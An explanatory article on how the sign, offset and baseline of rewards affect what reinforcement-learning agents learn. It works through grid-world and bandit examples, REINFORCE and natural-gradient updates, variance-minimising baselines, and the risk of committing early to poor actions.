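# How the sign and zero point of rewards change what agents learn

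## Rewards, baselines and the meaning of zero

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. Everything the agent cannot change at will is its environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent over many trials to maximize the total reward it collects, without ever showing it the correct action.

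Whoever sets an agent's rewards also chooses where to put zero. Adding 2 to every reward can change what the agent learns, or even which behaviour counts as best. In some tasks, though, it makes no more difference than switching from Celsius to kelvin makes to the warmth of a room.

### A small grid world

Sutton and Barto (2018) use a five-by-five grid in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook. The agent stands in one cell and can move north, south, east or west. An ordinary move earns 0. A move that would take the agent off the grid earns −1 and leaves it where it is. Two cells in the top row are special. Any move from cell A, second from the left, earns +10 and takes the agent to the bottom row of the same column. Any move from cell B, fourth from the left, earns +5 and takes the agent two rows down.

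The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and the agent starts in the central cell, three moves bring it to A and the fourth earns the reward of 10, which adds 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite. The grid task never ends, so an agent that earned +1 at every step would have an infinite return without discounting. With γ = 0.9, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

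A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, given as a probability for each action in each state. Examples are moving in all four directions with equal probability and always taking the shortest route to A. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. Under the random policy, the central cell is worth 0.7, cell A is worth 8.8 and the bottom right corner is worth −2.0. A is worth less than its reward of 10 because the agent lands on the bottom edge, where random moves often hit the wall. Under the policy that keeps going back to A, the agent collects 10 every five steps and the central cell is worth 17.8. Values can be used to rank policies because the same cell has different values under different policies.

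Actions have values too. From the centre, a step north leads to a cell worth 2.3 under the random policy, so the value of going north is 0.9 × 2.3, or about 2.1. A step south leads to a cell worth −0.4. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the state, which is how much better the action does than the policy's average there. The advantage is about 1.4 for north and about −1 for south.

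Because the agent never leaves the grid, this is a continuing task. If the run ended when the agent reached A and a new one began from some starting cell, the task would be episodic, like a game of chess or a trip through a maze. Sutton and Barto use one formula for both kinds of task by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and in which every reward is 0.

### Two ways to learn

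Policy-gradient methods store the policy itself as a set of adjustable parameters. The agent tries an action, and the method then raises or lowers the probability of that action in proportion to the return that followed. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described the classic family, REINFORCE, whose update in today's notation is

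change in parameters = α × (G − b) × ∇ ln π(a|s)

where α is a small step size, G is the return, π(a|s) is the probability of the action taken, and ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction in which that probability rises fastest. The remaining term, b, is the baseline.

Value-based methods store estimates of how much each action is worth and mostly pick the action with the highest estimate. The best known is Q-learning, which after every step moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

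Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn about the best policy while the agent follows a different one, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. REINFORCE is on-policy, which means it learns from actions its current policy has just sampled.

### Sign, offset and baseline

People who argue about "negative rewards" often run together three things.

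The sign of the raw reward alone determines very little about what an agent learns. Sutton and Barto give the example of a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright. A designer can give +1 for every step the pole stays up and end the episode when it falls, or treat the task as continuing, with discounting, and give −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise. Rewards are never negative in the first scheme and never positive in the second, but the best policy in both is to keep the pole up as long as possible. Multiplying every reward by −1, however, turns the best policy into the worst. When people talk about making rewards "all positive" or "all negative", they usually mean adding the same constant to every reward, which leaves the differences between rewards unchanged.

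That slide is an offset, a constant c that the designer adds to the reward at every step. With c = 2, the rewards in the grid become 12, 7, 2 and 1, all positive. With c = −11, they become −1, −6, −11 and −12, all negative. Questions about sign are therefore mostly questions about offsets. An offset changes the rewards themselves, and so changes the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise, but whether it changes the best policy depends on the task.

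A baseline enters later, after the algorithm has added the rewards into a return. The algorithm subtracts the baseline b from the return just before it updates the policy. The objective is still the original return, but the baseline changes the size of each update and often its direction. For example, a return of 3 counts as a success if b is 1 and as a failure if b is 5. A sensible baseline differs from state to state. In the grid, under the random policy, a return of 3 would be high from the bottom right corner and low from A. If the baseline is the value of the state, the return minus the baseline is an estimate of the advantage.

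It may seem odd that something which can flip the direction of an update leaves the objective alone. The reason is that probabilities add up to one. Average the baseline's contribution over all the actions the policy might have taken in a state, and the result is

Σ π(a|s) × b × ∇ ln π(a|s) = b × Σ ∇π(a|s) = b × ∇1 = 0.

On average, whatever the baseline b adds to the push on one action, it subtracts from the push on the others. The only condition is that b does not depend on the action the agent has just taken. Williams proved that under this condition the average update never points away from higher expected reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) remark in *Multi-armed Bandits*, an earlier chapter of the textbook, that a baseline of 1,000 would do as well as 0 in this respect. In practice it would do worse, because the baseline affects how widely individual updates vary around their average, and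 so how fast the agent learns.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Williams called the reward minus the baseline "offset reinforcement", though what he subtracted is a baseline in the sense above. Some methods also have features of both offsets and baselines. In *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm keeps a running average of the rewards and subtracts it from each new reward. The subtraction happens inside the algorithm, as with a baseline, but it applies to every reward before any return is computed, so it affects the task as an offset does. A useful test is whether the constant applies to each step's reward, which can change the objective in some tasks, or to the finished return regardless of the action taken, which can change only the learning.

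### What an offset does when nothing ends

In a continuing task an offset turns out to be harmless to the objective, and the derivation takes one line. Write the return with c added to every reward, then collect the terms that contain c:

(R₁ + c) + γ(R₂ + c) + γ²(R₃ + c) + … = G + c × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = G + c/(1 − γ)

The sum in brackets is a geometric series, which equals 1/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1. The added term does not depend on the state, the action or the policy, so every return rises by the same amount. Values are expected returns, so the value of every state and every action also rises by that amount under every policy.

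In the grid, where γ = 0.9, the added term is 10c. The table gives the value of the central cell under three policies: the one that keeps returning to A, a similar one that keeps returning to B, and the random one.

| Policy | Original rewards | Offset of +2 | Offset of −11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep returning to A | 17.8 | 37.8 | −92.2 |
| Keep returning to B | 13.5 | 33.5 | −96.5 |
| Move at random | 0.7 | 20.7 | −109.3 |

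In the last column, every number is far below zero, and the agent receives a negative reward for every move. The policies are still in the same order, with the same gaps between them. Advantages are also unchanged, because an advantage is the difference between two values, and both have shifted by 10c.

The best attainable values shift in the same way. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020), a short mathematical note, starts from the Bellman optimality equation, which sets the value of an action under the best policy equal to the expected reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. Suppose adding c to every reward raises all these values by a constant k. The left side of the equation then rises by k and the right side by c + γk, so the equation still holds exactly when k = c/(1 − γ). Since every action's value rises by the same amount, the best action in each state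 does not change.

Some researchers have concluded that an algorithm need not learn the absolute level. In *Relative Value Learning*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) trained a network to predict only the difference in value between two states. They combined it with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and on 49 Atari games it performed competitively with standard PPO, which estimates each state's value separately.

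The invariance rests on three assumptions, and much of the trouble with zero in practice comes from forgetting one of them. First, the task must never end under any policy, because a policy that can shorten or prolong an episode also controls how many times the agent collects c. Second, the offset must be the same at every step. If a designer adds 2 to the reward for each move that stays on the grid, but not for moves into the wall, the gap between them widens from 1 to 3 and the task changes. Third, the agent must optimise exactly. The derivation compares true values, so an agent that could compute those and pick the best policy would behave identically under any c, but this isn't guaranteed for an agent that is still working from estimates.

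Adding a constant to every reward in a continuing task also preserves the ordering of policies when they are judged by average reward per step instead of discounted return, as Naik and colleagues note. Returning to A earns an average of 2 per step, and returning to B earns about 1.67. Adding 2 to every reward raises these averages to 4 and about 3.67, so returning to A still ranks higher.

### Why moving zero matters anyway

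Real learners do respond to offsets, including in tasks where the derivation applies in full.

In the simplest case, a policy-gradient learner faces a bandit problem, which here has a single state and ten actions. Sutton and Barto drew the actions' true average rewards from a distribution centred on +4 instead of 0, which raised all the rewards together without changing which action was best. When the baseline was the running average of past rewards, the shift did not affect the learner, because the baseline rose with the rewards. With the baseline fixed at zero, the same learner found the best action much less often over the experiment's 1,000 steps, even though the average update was the same in both versions, by the argument given earlier.

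Q-learning doesn't use a baseline, but it is also sensitive to adding a constant to every reward. Naik and colleagues tested it on a continuing task in which the agent manages a queue. At each step a job arrives with one of four priorities, and the agent uses the number of free servers to decide whether to accept it, for a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8, or reject it, for a reward of 0. They ran five versions of the task, adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, and removed the constant after training so that the scores were comparable. By the derivation, all five versions are the same problem, but their learning curves differed substantially. When the algorithm also estimated the average reward and subtracted it from each reward, the five curves looked much alike.

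Even a method designed around differences needs a zero point. Höftmann and colleagues set the value of the first state in each stretch of experience to zero, which left an unwanted constant in their advantage estimates. The constant dropped out of the average update, but a large one could make individual updates noisier, so they added a procedure that compares the starting states with one another to keep the constant small.

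The theory gives no reason to prefer one zero point over another in these tasks, but in the experiments agents learn well with one and badly with another. The proofs concern average updates and true values, while an actual learner has only a limited number of sampled actions and estimates that have to start from some number.

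## Why positive-only rewards reinforce every action tried

REINFORCE makes an action more likely whenever the return minus the baseline is positive. If every reward is positive and there is no baseline, it makes every action the agent tries more likely, including the worst one. Working through one update by hand shows why the agent can still learn which action is best, and why it often learns slowly or badly.

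### One update by hand

Take a bandit problem, in which each action's single reward is also the whole return. The policy keeps a score θ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ exp(θ_b)

The sum runs over all the actions, so raising one score lowers the probability of every other action. To apply REINFORCE, the agent samples an action from these probabilities and then needs the gradient of ln π for that action. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives ln π(a) = θₐ − ln Σ exp(θ_b). Its derivative is 1 − π(a) with respect to the sampled action's own score, and −π(b) with respect to the score of any other action b. Multiplying by the reward r and the step size α gives the update, which Van Roy (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods*, writes out action by action:

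sampled action: θₐ ← θₐ + α × r × (1 − π(a))

every other action: θ_b ← θ_b − α × r × π(b)

Suppose an agent can choose among three actions, with rewards of 10, 9 and 8. The step size is 0.1, and all three scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 1/3. The agent samples the worst action and receives 8. That action's score rises by 0.1 × 8 × 2/3, or 0.533, and the other two fall by 0.1 × 8 × 1/3, or 0.267 each. Applying the softmax to the new scores raises the worst action's probability to 53%.

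With a baseline of 9, the same sample's reward becomes 8 − 9 = −1. The worst action's score falls by 0.067 and its probability drops to 31%, while the other two actions' scores rise by 0.033 each.

The table gives the changes for all three possible samples. Each cell lists the change in the score of the best, middle and worst action, in that order.

| Action sampled | No baseline | Baseline of 9 |
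|---|---|---|
| Best (reward 10) | +0.667, −0.333, −0.333 | +0.067, −0.033, −0.033 |
| Middle (reward 9) | −0.300, +0.600, −0.300 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Worst (reward 8) | −0.267, −0.267, +0.533 | +0.033, +0.033, −0.067 |
| Average of the three | +0.033, 0, −0.033 | +0.033, 0, −0.033 |

### What the average gets right

An agent with only positive rewards can still learn to distinguish good actions from bad ones, though people often claim otherwise. In the bottom row of the table, which has no baseline, the best action's score rises on average and the worst action's score falls on average, by exactly the same amounts as with a baseline of 9.

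The reason is that the actions compete for probability. An action's score rises when the agent samples it and falls when the agent samples something else. With probability π(a) the agent samples a, whose score gains α × r(a) × (1 − π(a)). With probability π(b) it samples some other action b, and the score of a loses α × r(b) × π(a). Adding up all the cases gives

average change in θₐ = α × π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

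where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. So r̄ appears in the formula even though nobody subtracted it. For the worst action the formula gives 0.1 × 1/3 × (8 − 9), which is the −0.033 in the table. A reward of 8 pushes the worst action up, but the rewards of 9 and 10 push it down slightly harder when their turns come.

The claim is closer to the truth about single updates. Ma's lecture notes, *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)*, describe the algorithm as pushing hard to make a highly rewarding run more likely, and pushing less hard when the payoff is low. A low positive payoff still produces a push in the same direction, and nothing in the update marks 8 as a poor result. In the example, the misleading push of 0.533 is sixteen times the average change of 0.033. If the policy stayed fixed, the agent would have to average about 145 samples to reduce the typical error in the worst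 action's change to the size of the change itself. With a baseline of 9, a single sample is that accurate.

In practice, the policy changes with each update. After one unlucky draw, the worst action has a probability of 53%. The average push on its score is still downwards, by about 0.037, but more than half the time the next sample will push the score up again. A long enough run of such samples can make the agent settle on that action permanently.

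How much this matters depends on how large the rewards are compared with the differences between them. Van Roy's notes describe two bandits, each with two actions and a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the first, the actions succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and REINFORCE with no baseline comes to concentrate on the better one. In the second, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.94, and the policy wanders erratically and doesn't reliably settle on the better action. While the two actions are equally likely, every success moves each score by α/2 in either bandit, but the average movement is a tenth of that in the first bandit and a hundredth in the second.

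A very small step size would let the agent average over more samples, but Van Roy notes that this makes convergence very slow. Subtracting the running average of past rewards made the second bandit converge reliably and at a reasonable speed.

Sutton and Barto's ten-action experiment has the same structure. The actions' true average rewards were centred near +4 with a standard deviation of 1, so the common level was about four times as large as the differences the agent had to find. The lecture slides *Policy-gradient methods* reproduce the full plot, in which dropping the baseline hurt performance at step sizes of both 0.1 and 0.4, so the poor result did not come from one badly chosen step size.

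### Why any baseline gives the same average

The average REINFORCE update points along the gradient of the expected reward, J = Σ π(a) × r(a). Only π depends on the policy's parameters, and ∇ ln π(a) equals ∇π(a)/π(a), so

∇J = Σ r(a) × ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) × r(a) × ∇ ln π(a).

The expression on the right is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so the agent can estimate it from a single sampled action without knowing the rewards of the other actions.

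Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves this average at ∇J, because the baseline's own contribution cancels out, as shown earlier.

The cancellation fails if b depends on the action taken. If the baseline in the three-action example were 10 after the best action, 9 after the middle one and 8 after the worst, every update would be zero, so the agent would learn nothing. The cancellation also requires the weights in the sum to be the current policy's probabilities, so it fails when the agent learns from off-policy data.

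Anything fixed before the agent picks its action may go into the baseline, including past rewards and the current state. Williams explicitly excludes the reward the agent has just received, since that depends on the action. Sutton and Barto's running average breaks this rule, because it includes the latest reward. The violation turns out to be harmless. If R̄ is the average of the first t − 1 rewards, then subtracting the average of all t rewards from the latest one gives

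(1 − 1/t) × (R − R̄),

which is what the permitted baseline would give, multiplied by a number that soon gets close to 1. The direction of the average update does not change.

Ma extends the argument to tasks with many steps by applying it to each step separately. When the agent chooses an action in state s, everything that led to s has already happened, so any function of s can serve as the baseline for that choice. The rewards the agent collected earlier in the episode are also constant with respect to that choice, so counting only the return from that step on leaves the average update unchanged and reduces noise. If the baseline is the value of the state, a rough estimate is enough, because errors in the baseline affect only the variance of the updates.

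### The least noisy baseline

Since every permitted baseline gives the same average, the choice between them comes down to variance. Write g for the gradient ∇ ln π(a) and |g|² for its squared length, and let E stand for the average over actions drawn from the policy. Adding up the variance over all the scores, and leaving out the step size, gives

variance = E[(r − b)² × |g|²] − |∇J|².

The last term does not contain b. Expanding the first gives

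E[r² × |g|²] − 2b × E[r × |g|²] + b² × E[|g|²],

which is quadratic in b. Its graph is a parabola, with its lowest point at

b* = E[r × |g|²] / E[|g|²].

At any other baseline, the variance exceeds the minimum by (b − b*)² × E[|g|²].

In the three-action example, |g|² is 2/3 for every action, so b* is the average reward, 9. The variance is 0.22 with that baseline and 54.2 with none. It rises equally on either side of 9, so a baseline of 18 also gives 54.2. The baseline of 1,000 mentioned earlier would leave the average update correct but raise the variance to about 655,000.

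Once the policy favours one action, the best baseline, b*, differs from the average reward. Suppose the agent has learned to choose the best action 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Sampling the best action barely changes the scores, with |g|² at 0.06, while |g|² is 1.46 for each of the rarer actions. The formula weights each reward by |g|², so b* is 8.71, closer to the rare actions' rewards than the average reward of 9.7 is. The variance is 25.9 with no baseline, 0.41 with the average reward and 0.07 with b*, so any sensible baseline gives most of the improvement.

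In his 1984 doctoral dissertation, Sutton proposed subtracting a running estimate of the reward, a method he called reinforcement comparison. Williams reports that it beat every other algorithm in Sutton's tests, which used very simple learners choosing between two outputs. According to *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001), Sutton thought the average reward was an intuitively good value to subtract but gave no analytical reason for it. Williams's proof applies equally to all baselines, so it gives no reason to prefer the average either.

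Dayan had meanwhile found the variance-minimising baseline for problems with two actions, in 1990:

b* = π(a₀) × r(a₁) + π(a₁) × r(a₀)

The baseline b* is like the average reward, but it weights each action's reward by the other action's probability. Suppose the two actions give rewards of 10 and 8, and the agent picks the better one 90% of the time. The average reward is 9.8, but b* is 8.2. With a baseline of 8.2, the better action's score rises by 0.18 × α whichever action the agent samples, so sampling adds no noise. With 9.8, it rises by 0.02 × α after the better action and by 1.62 × α after the worse one, which also averages 0.18 × α. By Williams's account, however, Dayan's simulations suggested only slightly faster convergence than with the average reward, and b* is harder to estimate.

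Weaver and Tao then provided the missing justification for using the average reward as a baseline, at least in continuing tasks. They showed that as the discount factor approaches 1, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward. Roughly speaking, rewards from the distant future dominate the return. A single action has almost no influence on those rewards, so its gradient has little connection with them, and the weighting by |g|² stops mattering. They tested this on a three-state task by estimating the gradient 300 times for each of a range of constant baselines. The best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward with a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average reward with a discount factor of 0.99.

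Weaver and Tao also tested the average-reward baseline on two control tasks whose rewards have opposite signs. In Puckworld, the agent steers a puck towards a target, and its reward is minus the remaining distance, so it is never positive. In the acrobot task, a two-link robot swings like a gymnast on a high bar, and its reward is the height of its tip, between 0 and 4. The baseline made learning more consistent in both tasks. In the acrobot task, all but a few of the 100 controllers trained with it matched the best hand-coded controller Weaver and Tao had, whereas controllers trained without it did so far less reliably. All-negative rewards thus cause the reverse problem, in which an agent without a baseline makes every action it tries less likely and again has to rely on the average over many tries to tell better actions from worse ones.

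In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) derived the best baseline for the general case of tasks with many states. They showed that the average reward can do worse than this baseline, which agrees with Dayan's experiments. The average works well when |g|² and the return are nearly independent, and less well the more closely they are related. In an earlier conference version, they compared the options on a three-state task. The average did better than no baseline, the best constant did better still, and letting the baseline vary with the state brought little further improvement.

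### Learning from success alone

Long before REINFORCE, engineers studied learning automata, simple devices that store a probability for each action and adjust it after every response from the environment. *Learning Automata* (Narendra and Thathachar, 1974) surveys the early work. In the simplest setting, the response is either a success or a failure, and the main design question is what the device should do after a failure.

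A reward-inaction automaton does nothing. After a success, it moves the probability of the chosen action a fixed fraction α of the way towards 1 and scales the other probabilities down to make room. Williams showed that the two-action version is a special case of REINFORCE, with success coded as 1, failure as 0 and no baseline. It learns only by pushing up whatever it has just done. Even so, if p is the probability of the better action, and d₁ and d₂ are the success rates of the better and worse actions, the average change in p is

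α × p × (1 − p) × (d₁ − d₂),

which is always in the right direction.

A reward-penalty automaton does the same after a success, but after a failure it cuts the chosen action's probability by the fraction α and gives the difference to the other action. Let c₁ and c₂ be the failure rates of the better and worse actions. Adding up the four possible outcomes, the average change in p is

α × [c₂ × (1 − p) − c₁ × p],

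which is zero when p = c₂/(c₁ + c₂).

Under these formulas, the reward-inaction automaton eventually settles on one action and stops trying the other. It usually settles on the better action, but not always, and a smaller α makes a wrong choice less likely. The IEEE overview *Learning automata* calls this property epsilon-optimality. By contrast, the reward-penalty automaton's probabilities keep fluctuating, and p averages c₂/(c₁ + c₂) in the long run. That average is 60% in both of Van Roy's bandits, since the failure rates are 0.4 and 0.6 in one and 0.04 and 0.06 in the other. In the first bandit, the automaton would succeed 52% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random and 60% for always taking the better action.

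The reward-penalty automaton fails to settle because its penalties grow as an action becomes dominant. After a failure, it lowers the chosen action's probability p by α × p, which is largest when the agent is nearly certain. Occasional failures of a good action therefore keep reducing its probability, and the average update does not follow the gradient of the expected reward. REINFORCE with a baseline also lowers action probabilities, but it does not have this problem. When it adjusts the probability directly, as in Williams's two-action version, a disappointing result lowers the chosen action's probability by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1.

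Barto and colleagues developed a compromise in the 1980s, the associative reward-penalty rule, which multiplies the response to failure by a factor λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 gives reward-inaction. With λ at 0.01 in the 0.96 and 0.94 bandit, the average upward and downward changes to the better action's probability cancel out when that probability is about 98%, so the agent gives up a little reward and keeps exploring. Williams found some evidence that this tradeoff is worthwhile. When he and others trained networks of such units, several obvious reward functions had severe false maxima, and REINFORCE often needed a carefully chosen reward function to find a solution. The reward-penalty rule generally succeeded with the simpler reward functions, though both methods were very slow.

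## How a low baseline can lock in a poor action

Suppose an agent draws a poor action early in training, and the action's reward is above the baseline. The update makes that action more likely, so the agent tends to draw it again, and the next update raises its probability further. Each repetition takes probability away from the better actions. The agent can recover only by drawing a different action, which becomes less likely each time. Averaged over all the actions the agent could draw, the update still increases expected reward, but the agent learns only from the actions it draws.

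*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls this committal behaviour. A committal update makes the action just taken more likely, whatever its quality. Most updates are committal when the baseline is low, because most rewards exceed it. With a high baseline, most rewards fall short, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat the action it just took and keeps trying the alternatives. This non-committal behaviour can slow learning, but it makes the agent less likely to get stuck on a poor action.

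### Same variance, different outcomes

Most earlier work on baselines aimed to reduce variance, so Chung and colleagues designed a test that held variance constant. They compared the baselines b* − 0.5 and b* + 0.5, where b* is the baseline that minimizes variance. The two produce updates with the same average, and with the same variance because they are equally far from b*. If only the average and variance mattered, the two baselines should work about equally well.

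The test was a bandit with three actions and fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting scores were 0, 3 and 5, so the policy began by picking the best action 0.6% of the time, the middle one 12% and the worst one 88%. The agents learned by natural policy gradient, which rescales the REINFORCE update to correct for the softmax, under which the same change in scores can shift the probabilities a lot or hardly at all. For a softmax policy, the rule comes down to changing one score:

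sampled action: θₐ ← θₐ + α × (r − b) / π(a)

Dividing the update by π(a) makes it large when the agent draws a rare action. The action's score therefore changes by α × (r − b) per step on average, however rare the action is. But a single draw can change the policy a lot.

Chung and colleagues ran 15 agents with each baseline. With a baseline 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline b*, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the middle action. With b* + 0.5, all 15 agents reached the best action, though this could take longer. With b*, some agents also settled on the middle action.

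Agents that instead used the policy's average reward as the baseline, the usual choice in practice, reached the best action. Once a policy favours good actions, its average reward tends to lie above b*, as in the earlier three-action example, so it is a less committal baseline than b*.

### The chance of never trying the better action

A smaller example makes it possible to calculate the risk. Two actions have fixed rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline is −1. Subtracting −1 turns the rewards into 2 and 1, so this is the same as training on positive rewards with no baseline. The policy has a single score θ, and it picks the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The natural-gradient updates are

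better action drawn: θ ← θ + α × (1 − b) / p

worse action drawn: θ ← θ + α × b / (1 − p)

With b = −1, drawing the worse action lowers θ, which makes the worse action likelier still. Proposition 1 of the paper covers any fixed baseline below 0 and any fixed step size. It states that the agent has a positive probability of drawing the worse action forever, with θ falling without limit. If the starting score θ₀ is at most 0, that probability is at least

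(1 − e^θ₀) × (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb)).

With θ₀ = −1, α = 1 and b = −1, the bound is (1 − e^(−1)) × (1 − e^(−2)), or about 0.55. Multiplying out the actual updates gives the exact figure.

| Draw | Score before the draw | Chance of the worse action | Chance that every draw so far was the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | −2.37 | 91.4% | 66.8% |
| 3 | −3.46 | 97.0% | 64.8% |
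| 4 | −4.49 | 98.9% | 64.1% |
| 5 | −5.50 | 99.6% | 63.8% |

The last column levels off at about 0.64. An agent that misses the better action five times in a row will almost certainly never try it. This is partly because the starting policy already prefers the worse action, but starting with no preference still gives 0.41. Also halving the step size lowers this to 0.24.

The average update is still correct. Weighting the two updates by their probabilities gives α × (1 − b) + α × b = α, so θ rises by α per step on average, whatever the baseline. θ can rise on average while falling in most runs because it rises by very large amounts in the others. At a score of −5.5, the agent draws the better action about once in 250 tries, and when it does, the score rises by nearly 500.

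Chung and colleagues simulated this bandit with a baseline of −1, running it 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 steps per run. The agent ended on the worse action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Agents also settled sooner with larger step sizes.

Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 removes the problem in this bandit, because then both updates raise θ. The minimum-variance baseline, which is 1 − p, makes both updates exactly α. Chung and colleagues also analysed what happens when a constant ε is added to it. The variance is the same for ε and −ε, but the guarantees differ:

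- If ε is below −1, the agent can get stuck on the worse action for good.
- If ε is between −1 and 1, the policy converges to the better action.
- If ε is 1 or more, the score eventually passes any given level, but the proof does not show that it stays there.

### When the least noisy baseline fails

With three actions, even the minimum-variance baseline can be too low. Take the rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 again, but start with equal probabilities. Then b* is 0.57, the average reward. The middle action's reward exceeds b* by 0.13, so drawing that action makes it more likely. As its probability grows, b* falls towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards, and the gap between its reward and b* widens. The middle action's score therefore rises by at least a fixed amount each time the agent draws it, as the worse action's score did in the two-action bandit. Chung and colleagues used the same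 argument to prove that the agent can keep drawing the middle action forever.

A baseline of 0.85 lies between the best reward and the second best. The best action's reward is 0.15 above it, so drawing that action raises its probability. The other two rewards are below it, so drawing either of those actions lowers that action's probability and leaves more for the best one. The best action therefore gains probability on every draw, even though the updates at the starting policy have nearly twice the variance they have with b*. Chung and colleagues call a baseline in this position a gap baseline and proved that, with fixed rewards, the agent reaches the best action with probability 1.

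A designer would need to know the two highest rewards to place a baseline in the gap between them, so the result is more useful for explaining why some baselines work than for choosing one. It helps explain why the policy's average reward works well as a baseline. Once the agent picks the best action often enough, the average rises above 0.7 and into the gap without the designer having to set it.

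Chung and colleagues then tried tasks with many states, which their proofs do not cover. One was a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one room, the two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room contains a goal worth 1. Reaching the farthest goal takes 14 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth 0.87 at the start, more than either of the others. Chung and colleagues calculated the action values exactly and shifted the minimum-variance baseline up or down by the same amount in every state.

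With the baseline shifted by −1, the agents got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Wandering without reaching a goal earns a return of 0, which is above a negative baseline, so the updates reinforced it. Agents with higher baselines generally earned more and kept their choices more varied, but they did not reach the optimal policy.

### How fast a policy can safely become certain

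A policy must eventually become nearly certain to settle on the best action, but if it becomes certain too quickly, it can lock in a poor one. Suppose the agent keeps drawing the same action, and the probability left for all other actions at draw t is 1/(t + 1)². The chance that it never draws another action is the product of 1 − 1/(t + 1)² over all draws, which is 1/2. If the leftover probability is 1/(t + 1) instead, the chance of T such draws in a row is 1/(T + 1). This goes to zero as T grows, so the agent will eventually draw something else. The boundary between the two cases is a leftover probability that shrinks like 1/t.

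Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, used this idea to define a measure called the committal rate. It describes how fast an action's probability would approach 1 if the algorithm were given that action at every step. For example, if the probability left for other actions shrinks like 1/t² after t steps, the rate is 2. Natural gradient with positive rewards and no baseline has an infinite rate, because the repeated action's score grows by at least a fixed amount per draw, which makes the leftover probability shrink exponentially.

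They also proved that there is a trade-off between converging quickly and being certain to converge. With exact gradients, natural gradient approaches the best policy exponentially fast, while the ordinary gradient's shortfall in reward shrinks only like 1/t. With sampled actions, an algorithm that has no outside information about which action is best must either converge no faster than 1/t or run some risk of never reaching the best policy. The analysis assumes that each action's reward has no noise.

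The same line of work changed the explanation of why baselines help. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, proved that natural gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1 if the baseline is the value of the state. Lower variance can't be the reason, because standard convergence proofs require the variance to stay below a fixed limit, and with or without this baseline it grows without limit as the better action becomes less likely. In the two-action bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, when the better action's probability is 1%, the variance of the natural gradient is about 97 with the value as baseline and 400 with a baseline of −1. At 0.1%, the figures are about 1,000 and 4,000.

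The value baseline makes the updates less aggressive. When a policy picks a poor action almost every time, its average reward nearly equals that action's reward, so r − b is close to zero and another draw barely changes that action's score. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, r − b cannot exceed the probability left for the other actions. After t draws, the score has then grown like log t and the leftover probability has shrunk like 1/t, which is just slow enough that the agent eventually draws a better action. As better actions gain probability, the baseline rises above the poor action's reward, and from then on every draw of the poor action makes it less likely.

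Reaching the best action can take a long time. In one simulation in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, the best of 20 actions had an average reward of 0.97 and the second best 0.95, with noise of about 3 in either direction. The policy initially picked the second-best action 88% of the time and stayed near a reward of 0.95 for about eight million updates before it escaped. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the true value of its policy, and with noisy rewards it requires a step size that shrinks during training.

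### Ordinary gradients and wider sampling

The proofs of permanent failure so far all concern natural gradient. Ordinary REINFORCE multiplies the sampled action's update by 1 − π(a) instead of dividing it by π(a), so its steps shrink as the policy becomes certain. Chung and colleagues proved that REINFORCE converges to the better action in a two-action bandit with any bounded baseline, provided the step size decreases at a suitable rate. Mei and colleagues proved a similar result for any number of actions in their 2021 paper.

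A low baseline can make an agent take impractically long to try a better action. Suppose an agent with two actions keeps drawing the worse one, whose reward exceeds the baseline by d. The chance that it has not tried the better action after t draws shrinks roughly like t^(−1/(2αd)), where α is the step size. With α = 0.1 and d = 1, that is t^(−5), which soon becomes negligible. With d = 10 it is t^(−0.5), so making the chance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many draws. Chung and colleagues found that ordinary policy gradient with a negative baseline could stay near the worse action. On a five-by-five grid with a nearby goal worth 0.8 and a more distant one worth 1, agents with negative baselines learned faster but sometimes settled on the nearby goal. Raising the baseline made the better goal more likely, up to the point where the extra variance hurt performance.

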